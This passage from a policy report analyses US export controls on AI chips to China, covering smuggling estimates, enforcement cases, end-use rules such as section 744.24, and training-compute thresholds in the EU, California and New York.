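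The first two conditions protect American supply, and the laboratory checks that the chips are no faster than the exporter stated. Only the last condition concerns who will use the chips, though the bureau's separate bans on military and other prohibited users also apply.

The relaxation applies only to chips going from the United States to users inside China or Macau. A Chinese company could have its application for H200s in Hangzhou judged case by case, but its subsidiary in Singapore would face a presumption of denial for the same chips. This is odd for a policy meant to limit what Chinese companies can do, because American officials can inspect a data centre in Singapore far more easily than one in Hangzhou.

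The table shows how the rules of December 2026 treat an order for H200s. It excludes the separate rules on what the buyer will do with the chips.

| Buyer | Location of the chips | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company | Japan | Not needed |
| American company | Malaysia | Not needed, but the exporter must report the sale |
| Malaysian company | Malaysia | Needed since November 2026 |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Malaysia | Needed; officials presume denial |
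| Chinese company | China | Needed; case by case if the exporter meets the conditions |

Strategic denial does not explain the January change well, because the government was now weighing revenue and market share against the aim of holding China back. When President Trump announced the change in December 2025, he attached a 25% fee for the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

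The change has had a modest effect so far. The Institute for Progress calculated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the rule by November.

### How many chips reach China anyway

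Researchers have to estimate how much AI compute is smuggled to China because smuggling is not openly recorded. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

Indictments and news investigations document nearly 300,000 of these, which sets the low end of the range. Higher estimates depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. Even the low end would equal about a quarter of the compute that China acquired legally or made at home.

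Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that, for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap fits large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

Nanos and colleagues give a larger estimate in SemiAnalysis, based on more recent data. They report that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China despite the restrictions. A large H100 system needs about 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. This is towards the top of Epoch AI's range, but newer chips do more work per watt, and the SemiAnalysis estimate came out seven months after Epoch AI's.

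Part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. They explain that China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that suggests AI systems. They put the trade visible in these statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

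The price argument is reasonable, but an average price can combine different goods, and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate relies on private data. Nanos and colleagues think the largest source of diverted chips may be re-exports from the United States. If so, the licence requirement for five other countries will not cover much of the trade.

Investigators who trace individual shipments find far less. Their evidence is the firmest, but it gives only a minimum. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that uses public records, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 1% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in seven months, and that most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

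### Megaspeed and the prosecutions

Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company with close ties to China, shows how hard it is to trace chips. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports compiled by Grunewald. It installed servers in South East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time.

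In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. The company found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any, and the US Justice Department is investigating.

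If Nvidia's later count is right, there may have been no smuggling. But locating $4.6 billion worth of servers took a special audit, and outsiders still cannot check the result, which comes from the company that sold the chips. Megaspeed's legal business also shows a limit of the headquarters test, since Chinese companies could use the chips without owning them.

Prosecutors have brought several cases since 2025. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four in which the accused allegedly used shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that a fake property company in Tampa was a front for shipments through Thailand (Fortune, 2026). The Justice Department announced another case, Operation Gatekeeper, on the day President Trump approved H200 sales to China (The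 Wire China, 2026).

In the largest case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. A company in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Grunewald, these would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity; all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. A seller who compared the order with the buyer's power supply would have had good reason to question it. Grunewald notes that most of the alleged cases involve a little-known company ordering far more chips than its business seems to need.

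In February 2026 the bureau fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million for illegally sending $126 million worth of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. A fine of twice the value of the goods should deter a company that plans to stay in business, but it is much less likely to deter a shell company, whose owners can abandon it.

The bureau has few resources for the size of its task. The software company SoftwareSeni puts the bureau's enforcement budget at $122 million a year, about one-twentieth the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. A more basic problem, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, is that officials have no effective way to track AI chips in large numbers. A bigger budget would pay for more inspections, but inspectors would still need to know which sites to inspect.

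### Whether leakage defeats the rules

Critics can argue that a control that lets this many chips through has failed. If the median estimate is right, about a third of China's AI compute comes from smuggled chips, and Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together probably make up almost half. The controls burden companies that obey the law, while buyers with enough money and patience still get the chips. The American Action Forum notes that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have built capable models despite their shortage of compute, and concludes that export controls can slow China but are unlikely to stop it.

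Defenders reply that slowing a rival has value even if some chips get through. Smuggled chips cost more and arrive later, and the manufacturer will not openly service them. They also tend to arrive in separate batches, which makes it harder to assemble the very large clusters that frontier training needs. On this view, a rule succeeds if China has less compute than it would have had otherwise.

Comparing the legal and illegal trade partly supports the defenders. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so the million chips that the January rule could allow would exceed the median estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. A single change in licensing policy could therefore matter more than several years of smuggling. But few H200s have arrived, which suggests that American licences are not the only thing limiting China's purchases.

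The disagreement is mostly about how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in a free market, which nobody can observe. A third of China's compute is a large share, but the rules may have made the total much smaller. Estimates of smuggling cannot settle the disagreement without an estimate of lost legal sales.

How much leakage is tolerable also depends on the aim. For strategic denial, the total matters most, and a few thousand smuggled chips barely change the balance between two countries. Keeping dangerous capabilities from a small group leaves less room for leakage. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese institutions would not train a frontier model, but they could support a narrow military one.

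### Bills before Congress

Congress is considering four bills that would tighten the controls, of which the Chip Security Act deals most directly with smuggling. It would require stronger tracking and safeguards for advanced chips and require companies to report suspected misuse. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by mid-2026. Tracking would help with a case like Megaspeed's, where nobody outside the companies could tell where the chips were. However, regulators cannot tell from a chip's location who is using it over a network.

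The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on chip exports into law. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and make exports to trusted allies easier. This would take some decisions away from the bureau, which can now change its policy overnight. The January rule, for example, took effect the day it was published, with no prior public comment period.

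The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. It would stop restricted companies from buying through subsidiaries and fronts, and would press allies to adopt similar rules. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would extend export-control authority to chips that foreigners use through the cloud.

Supporters have tried to attach some of these measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July they reportedly sought to include three of them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and the Senate version contained the AI OVERWATCH Act (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House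 and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for adding chip measures to the final defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The negotiators expected to release the text within days, but Congress had not yet voted on it.

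## When do export rules depend on what the chips are used for?

A Japanese company can import H200s into Japan without a US licence, but some planned uses of the chips can still require one. An end-use control is an export rule that applies when the seller knows the goods will serve a purpose specified in the rule. Three such controls directly affect AI chips, covering supercomputers in China (2022), AI models for weapons or military intelligence (2025), and data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies (2026).

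Controls based on what chips are used for come closer than any other part of US export law to regulating what people compute, but they apply only when the computing is for certain countries or companies. They have come to depend less on the customer's purpose, which a supplier can rarely see, and more on the number of chips and where the customer is headquartered.

### What a seller has to know

Under US export law, a seller can have "knowledge" of something without being certain of it. Being aware of a high probability that it is true is enough. Officials can infer that awareness if the seller ignored or avoided the facts, so a seller can't protect itself by asking no questions. In a May 2025 policy statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) warns exporters not to "self-blind".

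US officials can settle whether a sale needs a licence by writing to the company. In August 2022 they told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China, because the Chinese or Russian military might use them. The general rules on AI chips followed six weeks later.

Public guidance can have a similar effect. On 13 May 2025, the bureau issued three guidance documents that set new standards for knowledge, though they were not regulations, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. In one, the bureau stated that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in violation of US rules. US law forbids anyone to buy, finance, service or use goods while knowing of such a violation. After that, a company that used Ascend chips could hardly claim that it didn't know. The only exception was for testing a chip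 to find out what it can do.

Another of the documents listed warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) summarises them:

- The customer received no advanced chips before 2022.
- It gives only a home address but orders more chips than one person could use.
- Its usual business does not need many AI chips.
- Its address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list.
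- It runs data centres but does not confirm that it can power and house the chips.
- It rents out computing power but cannot confirm that its own customers are based outside China.

A seller that sees a warning sign must look further, and a senior official said that the bureau would seek larger penalties from companies that failed to do so. An order for more chips than the buyer has the electricity to run is a much more informative sign than the buyer not having existed before 2022. Many honest AI companies are that new, but the lack of electricity is harder to explain.

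### The supercomputer clause

The first of the three controls was part of the October 2022 rule, whose title ends with "Supercomputer and Semiconductor End Use" (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The control requires a licence for many kinds of chips and computer parts if the seller knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China. The United States later extended it to Macau and the other countries in Group D:5.

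The clause defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). One petaflop is 10^15 floating-point operations per second. The volume equals that of 400 equipment racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet each.

The limit on volume lets officials decide what counts as one machine. Without it, all the computers in a city might together count as a supercomputer. The definition also partly solves a problem that the General Accounting Office raised in 2000, that buyers could avoid export limits by linking many slower computers. Under the 2022 clause, chips that need no licence individually can need one because of what the buyer will build with them.

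Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, so about 1,500 of them reach 100 petaflops. They would fill around 50 racks, which take up far less than the permitted volume. But H100s already need a licence for China, so the clause mattered more for the H20 while Nvidia could still sell it there without one. The H20 is very slow on 64-bit numbers, but it performs about 44 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, so roughly 4,500 of them reach 200 petaflops.

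In April 2025 the Institute for Progress argued that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had very likely broken this rule by installing H20s in a facility that trained a large model. The important figure is the buyer's total, and only the buyer can be sure of it. A seller that delivers a few hundred chips at a time may not know that the buyer will combine them.

Whether the clause applies depends on where the supercomputer is, not on what it calculates. A Chinese company that built the same supercomputer in Malaysia would fall outside the clause, although other rules might stop the company from buying the chips. A weather service and a weapons laboratory in China face the same requirement, so sellers do not have to find out what the machine is for.

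### Models for weapons and military intelligence

For years, companies could avoid restrictions on buying chips by renting them. The bureau concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed where they were, and the customer received only the results. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them abroad. Megaspeed's business of renting servers to Alibaba relied on this gap.

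The May 2025 policy statement narrowed the gap for one use of chips, training AI models. BIS announced that a licence might be needed when someone knows that a model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and that the training is for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. This can affect a supplier that sells chips to a cloud company, and a cloud company that uses chips it already owns for such training.

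The licence requirement also applies to American citizens and companies that help with the training, even if they supply no chips. An American engineer working for a Malaysian cloud company could need a licence to set up a training run for a Chinese weapons institute.

This control depends on purpose more than the other two do, and it is probably the hardest to apply. A language model has no single use when training begins. The same model could answer customers' questions for a bank and sort intercepted messages for an intelligence agency, and its developer may not yet know that the agency will want it. A cloud provider knows even less. If providers needed a licence only when they knew of a military purpose, most commercial training for Chinese companies would remain legal.

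The bureau also warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that "could support" weapons or military intelligence, even if they had broken no rule. That is a much lower standard, because almost any capable model could support military intelligence. A foreign cloud company that depends on American chips might turn away Chinese customers as a precaution. The statement may have deterred more business than it prohibited, but it left providers to guess which customers the bureau would object to.

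### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

Section 744.24 of the export regulations, in force since 19 November 2026, replaces that guesswork with a numerical threshold. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based there. The rule applies whatever the computing power is used for, with one exception for recommendation systems.

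BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such an arrangement before. The May 2025 statement dealt only with training, but the new rule also covers running finished models.

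The bureau still does not license cloud services themselves, though the Remote Access Security Act would give it that power. The license requirement applies to the chips, when someone exports them or changes their use abroad. It does not seem to cover chips that stay in the United States, so a Chinese company might still be able to rent them in Virginia.

Suppose a supplier sells 1,000 H200s, with a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, to a Japanese data-centre company. The supplier needs a licence before shipping if it knows that the buyer will rent all the chips to Alibaba, but not if the buyer plans to serve only Japanese customers.

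The Japanese company may change its plans a year later and offer the chips to Alibaba. US export law can treat a change in how someone uses goods as a transfer, even if the goods do not move. The data-centre company would then need a licence itself. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they took no part in the original sale.

The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network and act as one facility, so operators cannot stay under the limit simply by dividing a customer's chips between neighbouring buildings. The rule also covers chips that a foreign manufacturer has built into its own servers. Many US controls exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this one applies however small the share.

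Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The bureau can't take back chips that have already arrived, but a cloud company that expects to buy newer ones has a strong reason to comply. An owner that plans to use its current chips until they wear out has less reason.

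The legality of past rentals is also disputed. Wiley's lawyers say that US export controls did not bar data centres from offering this kind of remote access before the new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", but Morrison Foerster finds some of the Bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". The dispute matters to companies that signed contracts with Chinese customers on the understanding that remote access was allowed.

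Officials will consider licence applications to rent chips case by case, whereas a Chinese company's subsidiary that wants to own H200s in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. Renting large numbers of chips therefore now has a better chance of approval than owning a few. This difference makes some sense because the chips' owner can cut off a renter, although rented chips provide the same computing power while the lease lasts.

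The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as ones that choose products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to Chinese internet companies, which use many AI chips for recommendations. It also means that a data centre must sometimes find out what its customer is computing.

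### What 12 million TPP can train

A TPP limit can be converted into a number of chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

These chips would draw 1.25 kilowatts each, or a little under one megawatt in total, not counting cooling. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s reach the same limit and would fill fewer than five of the company's 72-chip racks.

To find out how much training this allows, divide the limit by 16, the bit length commonly used in training:

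12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second

If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, they perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A customer could then complete a run of about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take about 386 days, and reaching 10^26 would take more than ten years.

The limit is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs, but it still allows useful models to be trained. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model of December 2024, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A data centre just under the limit could do that much computation in about four months, without a licence under section 744.24.

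Training with 8-bit numbers would take less time. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, the same limit allows twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. If developers could do all the work at 8 bits with the same efficiency, 760 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months. DeepSeek already used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training. A TPP limit therefore allows more FLOP as developers learn to train with shorter numbers.

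A customer could also rent from several data centres that have no links to each other. Ten such sites could each stay below the limit and together provide 7,000 H100s. Training one large model across them would be difficult, since the chips must constantly exchange results. But a developer could easily divide other work between them, such as testing many small models or answering users' questions. A customer might also connect the sites with its own software, possibly without the operators' knowledge. Morrison Foerster says companies should comment on the threshold and the method of adding up data centres before the 19 January 2027 deadline.

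### The same work for a different customer

All three controls name an activity, but none restricts it for everyone.

| Control | Activity | For whom | What the supplier must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer clause (2022) | Building or running a supercomputer | Anyone, if the machine is in a D:5 country or Macau | The machine's size and location |
| Policy statement (May 2025) | Training a model for mass-destruction weapons or military intelligence | Parties headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau | The customer and the model's purpose |
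| Section 744.24 (November 2026) | Using more than 12 million TPP in a data centre abroad | Companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau | The customer's headquarters and number of chips |

A French company could rent 100,000 H100s in Norway and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The company would have duties under the EU AI Act, but section 744.24 would not require a licence, however large the run. If Alibaba rented 1,000 of the same chips, section 744.24 would require a licence, even though Alibaba would need eight years to do the same amount of computation at 40% of peak speed.

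Under the definitions used here, these rules are actor-based controls that apply only to certain activities, so a Chinese company can still rent a few hundred chips to design cars or translate documents.

The exemption for recommender systems comes closest to a purely activity-based control. Under it, two jobs for the same Chinese company, on the same chips, can be treated differently because of what they compute. An exemption is easier to enforce than a prohibition because customers who want it have a reason to provide evidence, though they also have a reason to describe other work as a recommender system.

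This design suits the bureau's stated aim of making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American technology. It does much less to address dangerous models from other countries. If a group based in Canada rented 10,000 chips to train a model that could help design a pathogen, the number of chips would not trigger section 744.24. Older rules against assisting weapons programmes might apply, but only if the supplier knew what the group intended.

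### Can a provider know what its customers train?

A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer has rented and for how long, because it bills for them. It can use the billing records alone to calculate the largest training run the customer could have completed. It can also measure the chips' power use and network traffic. This information makes a limit on rented computing power much easier to apply than a ban on military models.

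The provider may also be able to tell training from other work. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of synchronized chips busy for weeks, with heavy data traffic between them, whereas the load on a service that answers users' questions rises and falls with demand. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that providers could use these patterns to classify work without reading their customers' data.

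A provider can't tell from the signals what a model is for. A recommender system and a language model can run on the same chips and produce similar traffic, and so can a civilian and a military language model. To tell them apart, the provider would have to examine the customer's code or data, but customers often encrypt these, and contracts may forbid the provider to look. In practice, it would have to rely largely on the customer's description of the model.

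Identifying a customer takes more work than counting chips, but banks have long had to do it. Their example has inspired several proposals for "know-your-customer" rules that would require cloud companies to verify their clients' identities. In 2023, Janet Egan and Heim proposed a version that would apply only to customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. Microsoft had called for similar checks a few months earlier.

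In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and keep records such as names, addresses and sources of payment. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with the potential to assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on which the AI reporting requirement was based in January 2025.

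Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the proposal, saying that collecting the records would be expensive and might conflict with foreign privacy laws. They also warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States, and said that providers often cannot see what customers do with rented machines.

The cost objection is strong against a rule that covers everyone who rents a small web server, but weak against one that covers only large AI clusters. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer with 760 H100s pays more than $13 million a year, so the provider can afford to investigate carefully who owns the customer. A threshold like the one Egan and Heim suggested would exempt almost all cloud customers.

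Section 744.24 also changes the argument about lost business. Under the 2024 proposal, a customer that disliked the checks could have moved to a Malaysian provider with the same Nvidia chips. The new rule applies wherever the chips are, so the Malaysian provider has to investigate its customers too. A Chinese company can still avoid the checks by using Chinese chips or finding a provider willing to break the rule.

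Providers cannot see their customers' work, and this remains a sound objection to rules that depend on purpose, such as the May 2025 statement, and to the exemption for recommender systems. The objection is weaker against the basic limit in section 744.24, because a provider needs to know only the number of chips and who owns the customer.

Ownership can be hard to establish when the customer wants to hide it. A Chinese developer could rent compute through a Singaporean reseller, which might divide the order among several new companies. The rule covers this indirect access, but each additional company gives the provider another set of records to check, often in a country where it has no staff.

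The original seller of the chips is even further from their users, because it may never deal with the companies that rent them, and leases can change every month. The warning signs of May 2025 give a seller limited help. They include a recommendation to check whether a data centre can power advanced servers that need more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 8,000 H100s. This check could expose a front company with no real data centre, but a genuine data centre would pass and could still exceed the new limit for Chinese customers with less than a tenth of that many chips.

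## How do training-compute thresholds work, and what do they miss?

A training-compute threshold, unlike section 744.24 of the US export rules, applies to any developer, wherever it is based, once the training of a model passes a set number of FLOP. The EU, California and New York have put such thresholds into law. A developer that crosses the threshold has to test its model and report on it but may then keep training, since none of these laws limits the size of a training run.

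### The thresholds in force and their duties

The EU AI Act uses two training-compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines and is roughly the point at which a model that generates text, speech, images or video counts as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers typically use that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters. The provider of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

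The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model (including by simulating attacks on it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers who publish their models openly are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary duties, but not from these.

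The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both errors. A provider may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP. The criteria include the number of parameters and the size of the data set, as reproduced in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act's full list also covers test results and the number of users.

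The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, which includes using it internally to provide a service to others. They may not apply to a developer that trains a very large model and uses it only for its own research.

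California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Any developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to the state, so the law covers some systems that are never released. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

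New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same revenue test and threshold of 10^26 operations, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Enforceable since August 2026 | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
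| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | In force | Publish a risk plan and model reports, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | In force from January 2027 | Publish a risk plan, report incidents within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 | Notify the government, share test results and security measures |

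The 2023 executive order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report too. The order had little time to work, because President Trump revoked it a month before xAI's Grok 3 came out, the first released model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

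### What binds American developers federally

No federal law requires an American company to report a large training run or test the resulting model. The government can use export law against particular models, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but its general policy on frontier safety is voluntary.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish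 it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Capability tests measure a model's danger more directly than training compute does. But developers can calculate training FLOP themselves, months in advance, whereas if a capability threshold is classified, only the government knows where it is.

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the President. Under its main terms, each company will set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The one-page text mentions possible future "laws or regulations" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating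 ambition*).

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking it. Duball describes it as a stopgap while Congress remains at an impasse (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits and incident reports from developers of advanced AI. None had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). For now, an American developer's enforceable duties based on training compute come from California and the EU, with New York to follow in January.

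### Why regulators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main case for thresholds. A regulator cannot examine every AI model closely, so it needs a simple way to choose the few that it will. Training compute is useful for this because it broadly rises with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A cloud company can check the figure without learning how the model works. Using more compute also costs more, so the burden of regulation falls on companies that can afford it.

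Developers can evade a training-compute threshold, but they usually gain little by doing so. With a given training method, a developer that cuts training short to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model, which is less of a concern.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They would use it only as a first filter. Once a model crosses the threshold, tests of its capabilities should determine which safeguards it needs. Such tests would also be a better trigger than compute, but they require a trained model. The number of users, another possible trigger, is known only after release.

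The computer scientist Sara Hooker rejects even this limited role for a fixed number. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so regulators who choose a number are claiming to predict something nobody can. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released seven months earlier with more than 20 times as many parameters. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10^24, about five times as much.

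Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the thresholds' purpose and misdescribes existing laws, which mostly use compute to trigger scrutiny and leave the choice of safeguards for later. This answers the concern about harmless models above the threshold, since their developers face only some paperwork and testing. But dangerous models below the threshold still wouldn't trigger scrutiny. Hooker's example is a warning about such models, although both models in it were far too weak to pose a catastrophic risk.

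Hooker would prefer a threshold that changes with each year's models and includes measures besides compute. The top-ten test in China's draft export list works on a similar principle. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already lets the Commission change the Act's threshold, and Recital 111, part of the preamble, calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. As of July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

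### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

At the central rate, the compute required falls tenfold in about 27 months. By May 2027, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match one trained with 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, but California's law would cover only the earlier model. At the ends of the interval, the tenfold fall would take about 17 or 47 months, so nobody can say with much confidence how fast a threshold becomes outdated.

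These gains may also be smaller for models far below the threshold, which concern regulators most here. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement appears only at large scale, and that small models have progressed considerably more slowly than earlier estimates implied.

Heim and Koessler point out that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls gradually, which gives regulators time to respond. The largest developers also use the better algorithms and have kept increasing their compute, so the most capable models have tended to stay above a fixed threshold. Models that newly fall below it have capabilities that the leaders had a few years earlier. Whether that matters depends on the capability. If a 2025 model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, an equally capable model trained with less compute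 in 2027 can't either, but not every later generation of models will be unable to help.

Lowering the threshold each year would keep models with those older capabilities covered, but it would also cover many more developers, including small ones. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving the threshold in either direction and do not choose between them. Regulators should raise the threshold if they learn that models just above it pose little risk.

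### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model learns from worked answers, so it can acquire abilities that would have taken far more computation to develop from raw text. (The use of distillation by Chinese companies to catch up with American ones is a separate question, about rivalry between states.)

In January 2025, DeepSeek released several smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its reasoning model R1. One of these models, built on Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5-32B, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several math and coding tests.

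DeepSeek did not give the total length of the examples. Suppose they averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them three times:

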